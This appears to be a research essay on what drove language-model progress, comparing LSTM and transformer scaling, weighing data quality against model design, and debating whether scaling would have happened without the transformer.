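These findings can be reconciled. Hestness and colleagues compared only recurrent language models, and the hybrid tested by Bansal and colleagues still used attention, so neither study compared a transformer with a network that had only a fixed-size memory. Both also measured exponents for data, while Gundlach and colleagues measured exponents for compute. One design could learn as well as another from extra data but use more operations to do so.

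Gundlach and colleagues found almost no difference in exponent between the two styles of transformer, or between transformers trained with SGD and those trained with AdamW. The transformer's exponent was also much closer to xLSTM's than to the old LSTM's. It therefore seems likely that most improvements shift the scaling curve and only major design changes alter its slope.

Comparing exponents between papers is unreliable. Gundlach and colleagues measured 0.093 for their current transformer, Porian and colleagues found 0.092 to 0.106 in a similar setting, and Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.154 with different data and a different tokenizer. That last difference is more than twice the gap between the exponents for LSTMs and transformers. Isolating the effect of architecture therefore requires training both designs on the same text.

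### Sorting inventions by their dependence on compute

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) also divide inventions into those that help at any scale and those that need large amounts of compute. They put the transformer in the second group and estimate a 20- to 50-fold compute gain from it. They based this estimate on FLOP figures published in the 2017 transformer paper rather than on their own tests. Both ends of the range come from comparisons with the same earlier system, which combined the predictions of several convolutional networks. The smaller transformer used about 23 times less compute than the English-to-German version of that system, which Sanderson and colleagues mislabel as English-to-French. The larger transformer used about 52 times less than the actual English-to-French version. Combining networks multiplies compute for a small improvement,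 so both comparisons exaggerate the gain from architecture. Neither comparison varies the amount of compute, so they can't show whether the gain grows with scale.

The researchers tested several other inventions on models with about 50 million and 110 million weights, training each model for 50,000 steps. In multi-query attention, all the parallel attention operations in a layer share one set of keys and values. In sparse attention, each token attends to only some earlier tokens.

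| Change | Group | Gain at 50 million weights | Gain at 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Helps at any scale | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position signal | Helps at any scale | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Multi-query attention | Compute-dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Compute-dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and colleagues see these results as support for their classification. But as the model grew, the gains from the supposedly scale-independent techniques shrank considerably, and all four gains moved closer to 1. If that trend continued, none of these techniques would make much difference in a large model. Two model sizes, both tiny by current standards, are too few to tell whether it would continue.

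The last two gains in the right-hand column also conflict with other numbers in the paper. At 110 million weights, the model with sparse attention reached a lower loss (3.418) than the baseline (3.542), so by the paper's definition its gain should be at least 1, not 0.96. The gain for multi-query attention has the same problem to a lesser degree.

Layer normalization, rotary positions and faster attention software together produced a gain of 3.48 in the smaller model, close to the 3.65 predicted by multiplying their separate gains. In the larger model, the combined gain was 1.80, against a predicted 1.92. This suggests that the gains from some inventions overlap very little, and it is another reason to doubt that the overlap in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues was as large as their fitted curves imply.

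### Progress compared with what?

When a gain depends on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method researchers use as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that are identical in design but trained with more compute each year. Their compute-equivalent gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, even though nothing new is invented, because their loss falls faster than that of LSTMs as compute increases. Their gain over ordinary transformers stays at 2, so the measured rate of progress against that baseline is zero.

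The choice of target changed an earlier estimate about tenfold, and it has a similar effect here. In Erdil and Besiroglu's image-recognition results, the compute needed halved every 7.7 months for 60% accuracy and every 0.67 months for 88%.

Holding compute fixed shows more clearly what inventions contribute on their own. Using the first version of the figures, Forethought reports that efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 at the budgets developers actually had, but would have risen only 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. At that fixed budget, efficiency doubles about every 13 months instead of every 7, and most of the gain comes from replacing the LSTM.

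At still smaller compute budgets, inventions may have mattered less than hardware. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better methods gave a developer with 10¹⁶ FLOP perhaps a 20-fold gain over the whole period, while hardware that doubles in power every two years improves 32-fold in a decade. The transformer most benefited developers who could afford to train very large models.

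## Model design against data quality, 2019 to 2025

By 2019 the developers of leading language models had switched to the transformer. Models have since improved more than growth in compute seems to explain, and some researchers credit better training data rather than better designs. The estimates in the last section can hardly test this, because they mostly measure loss on a fixed text. Cleaner or more educational training text barely helps a model predict old newspaper articles, but it can greatly raise its exam scores.

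### The case for data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) objects to dividing AI progress into compute and "algorithmic progress", which covers everything compute does not explain. Millidge wants to count data separately and expects it to account for a large part of that remainder. The main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2. Millidge considers the two models' architectures and training setups practically identical and attributes the improvement almost entirely to training data. Llama 2 learned mostly from lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 also learned from large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions.

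Millidge admits that the evidence is "theoretically just vibes", but proposes testing the claim by training models with an old and a new recipe, each on both old and new data, with the same compute.

Epoch AI partly accepts the argument and adds the example of distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's ability with about 3% of the compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, so some of the gains credited to data come from compute used earlier on another model.

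Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, separates data from four other kinds of progress: changes to the core learning algorithm, methods that make long texts practical, optimizations for particular hardware, and changes that are hard to express as efficiency, such as training models to reason. Byrnes guesses that changes to the learning algorithm, apart from the transformer itself and well-chosen settings for it, have improved efficiency by less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year.

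As a check, Byrnes considers nanochat, a small open project by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs about $73, while training GPT-2 cost about $43,000. Byrnes splits the 600-fold saving into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for optimizations and 8 for better data. These factors are guesses, and data's is only modestly larger than that of learning algorithms.

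### A reply from open models

One commenter on Byrnes's essay argued that published models contradict it. Gundlach and colleagues had tested only a handful of inventions, and the commenter listed 15 others from recent DeepSeek and Kimi models, including Muon, which the commenter credited with a 2x gain. But some of these techniques concern data or later stages of training, and the measured gains from Muon range from about 1.1x to 2x. A coauthor of the Gundlach paper also pointed out that it covers progress only up to 2023.

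The commenter compared three model families on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short passage. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched the scores of two open families from 2023, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, with roughly a tenth of the compute. DeepMind had not used distillation or data aimed at the benchmark, so the commenter took the gap as a sign of better methods that the Gopher paper did not spell out.

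Byrnes replied that the data could explain it just as well. Gopher's training collection contained 2.1 terabytes of books, about 20 times as much as the Pile, which the other two families used. Steady progress in methods should also have favoured the newer models. The comparison can't separate the effects of data and methods, because Gopher differed from the others in both.

### Seven recipes and seven corpora

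In September 2026, Patel and Han published an experiment much like the one Millidge had proposed on the Dwarkesh Podcast website. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one open model recipe and one public corpus of training text. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, which has a newer optimizer, position signal, normalization and feed-forward layers. The corpora range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and more carefully filtered.

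They trained models at five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, using the same tokenizer and sequences of 2,048 tokens. At each budget they tried several ways of dividing compute between model size and training tokens, and chose the one with the lowest loss on unseen text from the same corpus. They tuned the learning rate for most recipes but used the published rates for OLMo-2. Losses on different corpora are not comparable, so they scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks.

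Patel and Han use these scores to calculate compute-equivalent gains, by finding the smallest budget at which the newer recipe or corpus matches the reference model's score. At a reference budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, the gain was 12.0-fold for data and 3.7-fold for models. The newer corpus needed about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to match the reference score, and the newer recipe needed about 2.7 × 10¹⁸. At the 4.1-fold annual rate used earlier, these gains equal about 21 months of growth in compute budgets for data and 11 months for models.

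The Pile did much worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because its legal opinions, patents and computer code are of little use for OLMES questions. UltraFineWeb's developers, by contrast, filtered web pages with a program trained to predict which text improves a model's performance. Part of the 12-fold gain may therefore come from a closer match between the training text and the test. On another test, the gain from better data might be smaller, or a different dataset might score highest.

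### Why the gains do not multiply

If the two gains were independent, a developer who adopted both would save a factor of about 44 (12.0 × 3.7). But when Patel and Han compared the 2019 recipe and corpus with those of 2025, they found a joint gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Their error bars imply a six-year range of about 11- to 20-fold.

They also report that the effects of models and data on benchmark scores are mostly additive. In a grid of all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, adding one number for the recipe and one for the corpus explained 88% of the variation in scores. This probably doesn't conflict with the joint gain. Additive scores imply that gains multiply only if scores follow parallel straight lines when plotted against the logarithm of compute, and the scores of small models that are close to guessing probably don't.

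The invented numbers below illustrate a case in which every combination scores no better than chance at 10¹⁷ FLOP, and better recipes and data make scores rise faster from there.

| Combination | Points gained per tenfold compute | Points above chance at 10¹⁹ FLOP | FLOP needed for 10 points | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old recipe, old data | 5 | 10 | 10¹⁹ | 1 |
| New recipe, old data | 7 | 14 | 2.7 × 10¹⁸ | 3.7 |
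| Old recipe, new data | 11 | 22 | 8.1 × 10¹⁷ | 12 |
| New recipe, new data | 13 | 26 | 5.9 × 10¹⁷ | 17 |

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the new recipe adds 4 points, the new data adds 12 and both together add 16, so the scores are perfectly additive. Yet the joint gain is 17, not 44. No combination can reach 10 points with less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so no gain can exceed 100, and the new data alone already accounts for much of that range.

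A harder target would change the answer. To score 26 points, the old combination would need about 1,600 times the compute of the new one, if its trend continued that far. At this target, the separate gains are about 6.3-fold and 250-fold, which do multiply to about 1,600.

Other causes may contribute. The remaining 12% of the variation in scores includes both noise and any real interaction between recipes and data, which can't be separated because each of the 49 combinations had only one training run. An interaction confined to the newest recipes and corpora would hardly reduce the 88%. The gains could also fail to multiply if Patel and Han measured them from different starting points.

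Starting from the 2019 combination, the credit each improvement gets depends on which comes first. A developer who already has the 2025 corpus saves only a factor of about 1.25 by adopting the 2025 recipe, and possibly nothing, given the error bars. A developer who adopts the new recipe first saves a factor of 3.7, then another factor of 4 by switching to the new corpus. Data saves more in both cases, but only slightly more in the second.

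### What a small experiment misses

Patel and Han warn against concluding that model research mattered little. They think it mainly made more compute usable, by preventing failures in long runs and by keeping large models within the limits of memory and chip speed. At 20 tokens per weight, a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP trains a model with only about 290 million weights. An older recipe can usually complete such a small run, so the experiment captures almost none of the benefit of techniques such as query-key normalization, which developers adopted mainly for stability. Even at this size, training with the GPT-3 recipe on the Pile produced sudden jumps in the gradients.

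The value of data could also change with scale. Patel and Han expect strict filtering to help large models less, because large models have the capacity to learn from mediocre text and filtering leaves less text to learn from. But a larger corpus should become more valuable at larger scales. At 20 tokens per weight, training would exhaust OpenWebText at about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, just above the largest budget in their experiment. The experiment therefore mostly measures the effect of data quality and misses much of the benefit of more data.

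Other evidence suggests that model design mattered more. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026), by one of the researchers behind the LSTM and transformer experiments, analyses the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as fast as possible, using fixed data. The record-holders use about 30 times less compute than a GPT-2-style baseline, which the post converts to a 1.6-fold improvement a year from 2019 to 2026. Patel and Han found only 1.24-fold a year for models. The researcher guesses that data quality was worth a factor of 2 to 4 over a similar period, and that much of GPT-2's inefficiency came from repeating a small dataset about ten times.

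The speedrun probably exaggerates progress, since contestants tune their methods for one small model and some of the tricks probably won't work on larger ones. It also measures progress by loss, while OLMES measures correct answers to exam questions. Model improvements look more important on the speedrun, and data looks more important on OLMES, so the claim that data drove most progress is much better supported for benchmark scores than for loss.

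### How training loss turns into test results

The relation between these two measures is the subject of *LLMs on the Line*, in which Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 6,000 checkpoints (saved copies of models, many from partway through training). For each checkpoint they compared the loss on general text, L_text, with the loss on the correct answers to test questions, L_test. The two followed a curve of the form

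L_test = K·(L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

where E_text and E_test are the lowest losses the model could reach, and K and κ are fitted numbers. As a model trains, it moves down its curve. The researchers then changed one thing at a time to see whether the curve itself moved.

Changing the training data had a large effect. Switching from Llama, a transformer, to the recurrent Mamba had very little effect, and changing the model's size, the learning rate or the length of the training texts had almost none. The table shows models with about 420 million weights after about 8 billion tokens. The general-text figure is an average over five collections, and the test figure is an average over five benchmarks.

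| Training data | Design | Loss on general text | Loss on test answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (filtered web pages) | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |

The Llama models trained on C4 and FineWeb-Edu have the same average loss on general text, but the FineWeb-Edu model's loss on test answers is 0.74 lower. The largest difference between the two model designs is 0.16. Measuring only loss on general text would have missed most of the benefit of FineWeb-Edu.

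This result concerns only how a given loss translates into test performance, so an architecture can still be valuable for reaching that loss with less compute. Tay and colleagues found a large gap in test scores between an MLP-Mixer and a transformer with the same loss, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues go too far in thinking that other architectures are unlikely to behave differently. The benchmarks in the table also use short questions, which hardly test a recurrent network's weakness at finding details in long texts.

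### How far transformer designs are interchangeable

GPT-2 already had attention, residual connections and normalization of each branch's input, so Patel and Han compare later transformers with an early one. The small gain they found from model design is compatible with a very large gain from the LSTM to the transformer. It suggests that many of the refinements since 2019 were optional, at least for small models answering short questions. A developer who kept the GPT-2 recipe could have matched OLMo-2 at this scale by using less than four times the compute or by finding better data.

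Small experiments and weak training data can both hide differences between designs. Allen-Zhu notes that better data lets models learn more skills within the same budget, which makes comparisons between designs more meaningful.

Even ordinary transformers differ in how well they handle long texts. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) trained 26 models with 7 to 8 billion weights on the same 140 billion tokens, then trained each on another 10 billion tokens of longer texts. They varied normalization, how attention operations shared keys and values, the use of sliding windows and the length of the original training texts. Every option came from a recent Llama, Qwen or Olmo model.

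Before the extra training, the models scored almost the same on short benchmarks. Afterwards, they scored from 29.9 to 56.4 on a test with 32,000-token inputs. Most of the design choices did little harm alone but much more in combination. Sliding windows lowered the score by about 1 point in a model without shared keys and values, and by an average of 9 points in models with them. Query-key normalization was among the more harmful choices.

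Llama 3 adapts to long texts unusually easily. Meta has not disclosed its training data, so this advantage could have come from either the data or the design. Bertsch and colleagues reproduced it while training every model on the same data, so it came mainly from the design. After 50 billion tokens of training on long texts, the worst design still scored below what the Llama 3 design reached after 1 billion.

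## Whether scaling would have gone ahead without the transformer

GPT-2 and the recipes that followed it were all transformers, so comparing them can't show what would have happened without that design. Slower progress might then have kept companies from paying for larger models. Two people who took scaling seriously argued about this in 2021.

### The 2021 argument

The argument took place on LessWrong, an internet forum popular with AI forecasters. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had argued that progress is mostly smooth because many people in a large field are already looking for improvements, so one clever idea rarely produces a big jump. He did not count the step from LSTMs to transformers as an exception, because he thought the gain was not that large. He would have been more surprised by an idea that made a method start scaling when it hadn't been before.

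The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that the transformer was such an idea. Gwern cited the plateau Kaplan and colleagues had found in LSTMs and thought hardly anyone had trained an LSTM with more than 100 million weights, because larger ones gained too little. In Gwern's view, without transformers OpenAI might have put $10 million into a recurrent GPT-3, been disappointed and given up. Other companies would then have had nothing to copy, and the field would have waited for a new approach or for computing to get cheaper over decades. Gwern thought observation supported this, since no recurrent network had appeared that kept improving.

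Christiano answered that nobody can directly observe a counterfactual. The outcome depends on what researchers would have done instead and on what exactly is missing from the imagined world. By 2017 attention was already popular in combination with LSTMs. Gwern's world might be one where nobody took up attention at all, or one where everyone used it for translation but never used self-attention, which relates parts of the same text to each other. Christiano was willing to accept Gwern's conclusion for some of these worlds but might consider the worlds implausible.

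Gwern's claim about size is wrong if all weights are counted. Google researchers trained LSTM language models with about a billion weights in 2016. In early 2017, Noam Shazeer and colleagues placed mixture-of-experts layers between LSTM layers and reached 137 billion. But most of these weights were in word-embedding tables or in experts that are inactive for any given token, so the models are weak evidence that a much larger recurrent memory was worthwhile.

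The size of the transformer's advantage matters more. Gwern also cited speech experiments by Droppo and Elibol, and a loose extrapolation from them to GPT-3's compute gave the transformer only about a 6-fold gain. Gwern considered this a lower bound because the speech task was too easy. Compute budgets growing 4.1-fold a year would make up a 6-fold gain in about 16 months, a delay that would hardly have ended the investment. The curves fitted by Gundlach and colleagues imply a much larger advantage. On those curves, an LSTM trained with GPT-3's compute would only match a transformer trained with about 500 times less, which is slightly less than GPT-2 used. That is close to what Gwern expected, but it is extrapolated from tiny one-layer networks, and the rebuilt LSTM in *ParaRNN* performed about as well as transformers at 7 billion weights.

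Investors would also have wanted to know in advance how much a larger budget would improve a model. In a forum discussion titled *There were no continuous language model scaling laws before the transformer architecture*, one participant disputed the title by citing a 2017 study by Hestness and colleagues, which came out half a year after the transformer but found power laws for LSTMs. A company could therefore have forecast the returns on a larger recurrent model, although it might have decided not to invest if the curve was shallow.

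Christiano also made the more checkable prediction that gains from single ideas would shrink as the field grew, and that within a few years even a 4-fold gain would be very surprising. Christiano admitted that the transformer's original translation results were evidence against the smooth view, and put the gains at roughly 100-fold for German and 10-fold for French. Another forum member redid the calculation and got anything from no gain to more than 300-fold, depending on the method. Since then, most individual improvements to the transformer have given less than a 2-fold gain, as Christiano expected. Mixture of experts may have given more, but that idea was already several years old in 2021.

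### Whether successful designs are all alike

In a later comment, Gwern seemed to take the opposite side, writing that deep learning architectures "fail in many different ways, but the successes are alike". Gwern argued that a design has to pass signals and gradients through without letting them explode or fade, and that the differences between designs that manage this disappear at scales companies can already afford. Gwern called transformers "basically better-optimized RNNs" and denied that attention was magical, but also expected that far better architectures exist and haven't been found yet. One participant in the 2021 discussion had already noticed the tension, recalling that Gwern used to think recurrent networks might have held up with minor fixes.

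The two positions are compatible. The LSTMs of 2017 failed the requirement on long texts because their gradients faded with distance. The transformer met it, and other designs that met it would have done about as well. Gwern's 2021 prediction then describes a world in which nobody found any design that met the requirement.

But the later comment makes that world seem less likely. Suppose there were ten workable designs, and researchers had a 10% chance each year of finding any particular one. The chance of finding none in three years would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If only one design worked, the chance would be 73%. These numbers are invented, but the more interchangeable the successful designs are, the less likely it is that removing one would have stopped the field.

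Gwern could answer that no such recurrent network appeared. The strength of this evidence depends on whether researchers were trying to build one. In another exchange on the forum, one person predicted with about 80% confidence that convolutions and LSTMs, with better training, would match the best language models within three years. Someone replied that people had tried this for years before the transformer and now had less incentive to try. The failures before 2017 support Gwern, but the later shortage of rivals is much weaker evidence because most researchers had stopped looking.

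Competitive alternatives to the transformer eventually appeared. Hazy Research's *Is AI Rare or Everywhere?* (2023) argued that language models do not seem to need transformers, citing Hyena, a design with no attention. The 7-billion-weight LSTM followed in 2025. These dates make it hard to estimate how long scaling would have been delayed without the transformer. Researchers would have worked much harder on alternatives if they had needed one, but they would also have lacked a working transformer to learn from.

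### The case that methods matter little

Gwern's later comment resembles an argument in "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards). Sutton wrote that researchers had repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs, which helped for a while, but that general methods able to use more computation eventually did better. In chess, programs based on massive search beat those based on human understanding of the game, and the same happened in Go two decades later. In speech and vision, learning from data replaced hand-made rules about sounds and edges. Sutton's explanation is that researchers plan as if their computing power were fixed, but over a slightly longer period computation becomes far cheaper, and methods that can't use the extra fall behind.

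Sutton's essay recommends search and learning because they keep improving as computation grows. This is a claim about which methods win, though people often read it as saying that methods don't matter. If an LSTM's predictions improve much less with extra compute than a transformer's, Sutton's argument favours the transformer. So someone can accept the bitter lesson and still agree with Gwern that progress depended on finding a design that scaled.

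Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, goes further. In February 2026 Amodei told Patel, in *Dario Amodei*, about a document from 2017 called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". (Amodei recalls that GPT-1 had just come out, which would put it in 2018.) It held that clever techniques matter very little, and that progress depends on only a few factors. Amodei remembers seven:

1. the amount of compute
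2. the amount of data
3. the quality and breadth of the data
4. the length of training
5. a training objective that can keep driving improvement at any scale
6. and 7. normalization or conditioning, to keep the computation numerically stable

Some inventions are relevant to the last two, since residual connections, normalization and their substitutes all help provide this stability. By this list, stability is necessary but no particular device for providing it is, which agrees with the experiments described earlier.

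Attention is harder to classify because it depends on how broadly conditioning is defined. An LSTM's gradient fades over a long text much as it does through many plain layers, so attention could count as another way to improve conditioning. But if conditioning includes everything that lets a network learn from distant text, it covers much of what people mean by a good architecture, and the claim that techniques hardly matter becomes much weaker. If it means only numerical stability, the list omits the difference between a fixed-size memory and direct access to earlier tokens, which affects recall even in networks that train stably.

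Amodei's best example concerns data. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of books and did not generalize well to other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad range of web pages, and when given a list of house sizes and prices, it could roughly continue the pattern. Both models were transformers, so replacing recurrence can't explain the improvement. It is still unclear whether an LSTM trained on the same web pages would have improved in the same way.

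Amodei still holds the hypothesis and thinks that reinforcement learning now improves with scale as pretraining did. But these later successes are weak evidence about whether scaling needed the transformer, because developers have achieved them mostly with models that use attention.

### Ages of research and scaling

Ilya Sutskever, a co-inventor of AlexNet and co-founder of OpenAI, gives ideas a larger role. In Patel's November 2025 interview, *Ilya Sutskever*, he called roughly 2012 to 2020 an age of research and roughly 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Researchers tried many things to see what worked, and then companies scaled up a recipe they already had. Companies liked scaling because more data and compute reliably gave better results, while nobody can be sure what a research team will find. Sutskever expected another age of research to follow, with very large computers.

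This account partly supports Gwern, since the money went to a recipe with predictable returns. But the ages aren't sharply divided. As Patel pointed out, the compute used for experiments grew throughout the first age. Better hardware let researchers test ideas that their predecessors could only demonstrate on a tiny scale.

The decisive experiments still took little compute. Sutskever noted that AlexNet needed two GPUs (graphics chips) and that no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64, which he compared to about two current GPUs. Patel objected that the transformer did not become famous immediately, and that people adopted it because it kept working at larger scales. Sutskever agreed.

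A good design may therefore take little compute to invent and much more to recognize, especially if its advantage grows with scale. Without the transformer, a good substitute might have appeared in a small study and never been developed further because nobody had a reason to test it with a large budget. Sutskever also complained that scaling had led everyone to do the same thing, leaving more companies than ideas. This is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from the lack of well-funded rivals after 2020.

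### How soon others would have found it

Most of the transformer's parts existed before 2017. In September 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention to recurrent neural networks for translation. Earlier networks of this kind compressed the whole source sentence into one list of numbers. Theirs kept a list for every source word and used attention to choose among them before producing each word of the translation.

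In 2016 Ankur Parikh and colleagues used attention without recurrence in a model that classified whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The model matched each word with the relevant words in the other sentence, used a small feed-forward network to compare each word with its matches, and added up the results. The basic version ignored word order but did as well as the best LSTM systems with far fewer weights. An optional step also applied attention between words in the same sentence.

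Jakob Uszkoreit co-wrote both the 2016 paper and the transformer paper, so the 2016 model is better evidence of where the idea came from than of how many other groups were close to it.

A more independent example comes from Facebook, where Jonas Gehring and colleagues published a translation system in May 2017, a month before the transformer paper. It combined convolutions with attention and could process all positions of a training sentence in parallel. According to the transformer paper, it scored 25.2 BLEU on English to German after training with 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, slightly better than Google's recurrent system with less than half the compute. The smaller transformer then scored 27.3 with about a third of the convolutional system's compute. Facebook's design was clearly worse than the transformer, but without the transformer, researchers who wanted to avoid step-by-step training could have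 built on it. They probably would have had more than the plain LSTM to work with, although nobody knows how well a language model developed from the convolutional system would have scaled.

The mathematics of attention is older still. In *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi describes it as a reinvention of kernel smoothing, a method from the 1960s. Kernel smoothing predicts the value at a new point by averaging the values at known points, with more weight on similar points. In attention, the new point is the query, the known points are the keys, and the values at those points are still called values. The transformer's addition was to learn all three from data and to repeat the operation through many layers.

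Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-inventor of the LSTM, makes broader claims of priority. In 1991 he described a network that changes the weights of a second network by adding products of two lists of numbers. This is essentially the matrix-memory update v·kᵀ described earlier, without a keep gate. Schmidhuber presents it as an early transformer with linear attention. It does resemble the 2017 design, but it lacked the softmax and direct access to every earlier token that distinguish that design.

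He also describes the residual network as a highway network with its gates left open. Rupesh Srivastava, Klaus Greff and Schmidhuber published highway networks in May 2015, seven months before the residual network. Each layer computes

y = T(x)·F(x) + (1 − T(x))·x

where T(x) is a learned gate between 0 and 1. A residual network adds F(x) and x in full. A single gate can't do that, because raising the share of one term lowers the share of the other, so the two designs match exactly only if each term has its own gate.

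If Schmidhuber is right, the main ideas existed decades before anyone had the hardware to exploit them, which supports the view that compute was the bottleneck. But the 1991 idea attracted little interest even in the years when researchers were already training large networks on GPUs. A published idea can go undeveloped for a long time, so we can't infer from its early publication how soon it would have been useful.

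In an earlier interview, Patel asked Sutskever what would have happened if he, Geoffrey Hinton and a few other pioneers had never been born. Sutskever guessed that deep learning would have arrived perhaps a year later, and at most a modest number of years later, because faster GPUs would have made the experiments easier anyway. But he also said that the transformer was obvious to almost no one, so his estimate for deep learning doesn't necessarily apply to it.

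Gwern has tried to make the transformer look more obvious. *You Could've Invented Transformers* proposes a tutorial that starts with counts of short word sequences and solves one problem at a time. It moves to word vectors, which share information between similar words, then to convolutions, which apply the same pattern detector throughout a text, and then to MLP-Mixer, which lets every position influence every other with fixed weights. Dynamic convolutions then make the weights depend on the words. Gwern calls the next step, to queries, keys and values, the trickiest.

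The tutorial is explicitly an imaginary history. Two of its steps toward attention, dynamic convolutions (2019) and MLP-Mixer (2021), came after the transformer. The route shows how the pieces fit together, but researchers in 2017 could not have followed it.

### Inevitable but not necessarily dispensable

When several groups independently reach the same idea within months, that is good evidence that it would have arrived soon without any one of them. Highway networks and residual networks are an example, but no comparable pair exists for the transformer, partly because other groups could read the first paper before they reached the idea independently.

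But only a working alternative, such as the image networks without normalization, can prove that a different solution would have worked. Finding the same solution twice doesn't prove this, and may even suggest that there are few good alternatives.

The transformer could therefore have been both inevitable and necessary. Perhaps someone was bound to find it by 2020, but large language models would have been impractical until someone did. In that case, hardware alone would not have been enough, but a forecaster who extrapolated hardware trends could still have got the date nearly right, because researchers would reliably have found the method once the hardware was ready.

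### Two LSTMs that did better than expected

In 2019 Stephen Merity set out to show that language modelling could have developed differently. His SHA-RNN combined an LSTM with a simplified feed-forward layer and a single attention operation, where the transformer uses many. *Language Modeling on One GPU*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model trained in less than a day on one GPU.

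Merity tested SHA-RNN on enwik8, a file of Wikipedia text, where the score is the average number of bits needed to encode each character. SHA-RNN needed 1.068 bits, while a transformer with twice as many weights needed 0.99. A version of Transformer-XL, another transformer, did better than SHA-RNN with fewer weights. So Merity's network came close to the best results but didn't match transformers of its size.

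SHA-RNN resembles what researchers might have built if they had kept both LSTMs and attention. It makes Christiano's objection to the 2021 argument more plausible, since the realistic alternative to the transformer was probably stronger than the plain LSTMs in Gwern's graph. But a one-day run can't show whether such a hybrid would have justified a $10 million budget, and its LSTM would still have had to process each sequence one step at a time during training.

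OpenAI had already used a very large amount of compute to train an LSTM, though for a game. OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. Most of its 159 million weights were in a single LSTM layer with 4,096 units. It learned by playing against copies of itself for ten months, and in April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions. OpenAI estimated the training compute at about 770 petaflop/s-days, or 6.7 × 10²² FLOP. That is about a fifth of what GPT-3 used a year later, and far more than GPT-2 used.

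OpenAI Five shows that LSTMs could make good use of a large compute budget, but it leaves open whether they could have done so on long documents. OpenAI spent most of the compute on more practice, about 45,000 years of play, and the network was small by the standards of later language models. The game also supplied a fresh description of the current situation at every step, so the LSTM had less to remember than it would have with text. During training, OpenAI cut off the gradient after 16 steps, about two seconds of play.

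Success in games might also have kept OpenAI investing. If recurrent language models had disappointed, the company would still have had evidence that enormous training runs could produce impressive results, and a reason to look for a network that could do the same with text. In Gwern's scenario, it would have had to give up on language despite this.

### How hardware selects ideas

Sara Hooker argued in a 2020 essay, "The Hardware Lottery", that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it isn't better than its rivals. Deep neural networks are one of her main examples. Researchers had most of the basic methods by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were poor at running them. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognize cats. A year later, other researchers did a similar task with a few GPUs, chips developed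 mainly for video games.

Sutskever similarly traces both the data and the hardware to cheaper transistors, which led to personal computers and then to the internet and its data, and also to GPUs for gaming. He does not think they became available together by coincidence, but he can imagine the GPUs arriving five or ten years later if gaming had not created a market for them.

By Hooker's argument, the transformer's advantage depended partly on the chips people could buy. GPUs are poorly suited to the LSTM's step-by-step training, which would have been less of a handicap on chips designed for long chains of small steps. Gwern's critics therefore have an alternative in principle, but the LSTM's supporters in 2017 had to train on the chips that existed then. The transformer could have been necessary on those chips but not on others.

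The same argument also supports Christiano's view. GPUs gave every language researcher the same reason to look for networks that process all positions at once, and by mid-2017 both Google and Facebook had built some. The hardware limited the possible substitutes for the transformer, but it also led more people to look for them. Some parallel design would therefore probably have replaced the LSTM, though we can't tell from this whether it would have been as good as the transformer.

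Sutton and Amodei treat computation as one general resource, but Hooker argues that it always comes in a particular form, and that fast matrix multiplication helps only the methods that can use it. Engineers also improve chips and software for the designs that most people already use, so a new design has to be much better to displace them. MiniMax, for example, had difficulties with immature software for linear attention. The transformer's long dominance is therefore partly a result of its early success, and is weak evidence that no other design could have taken its place in 2017.
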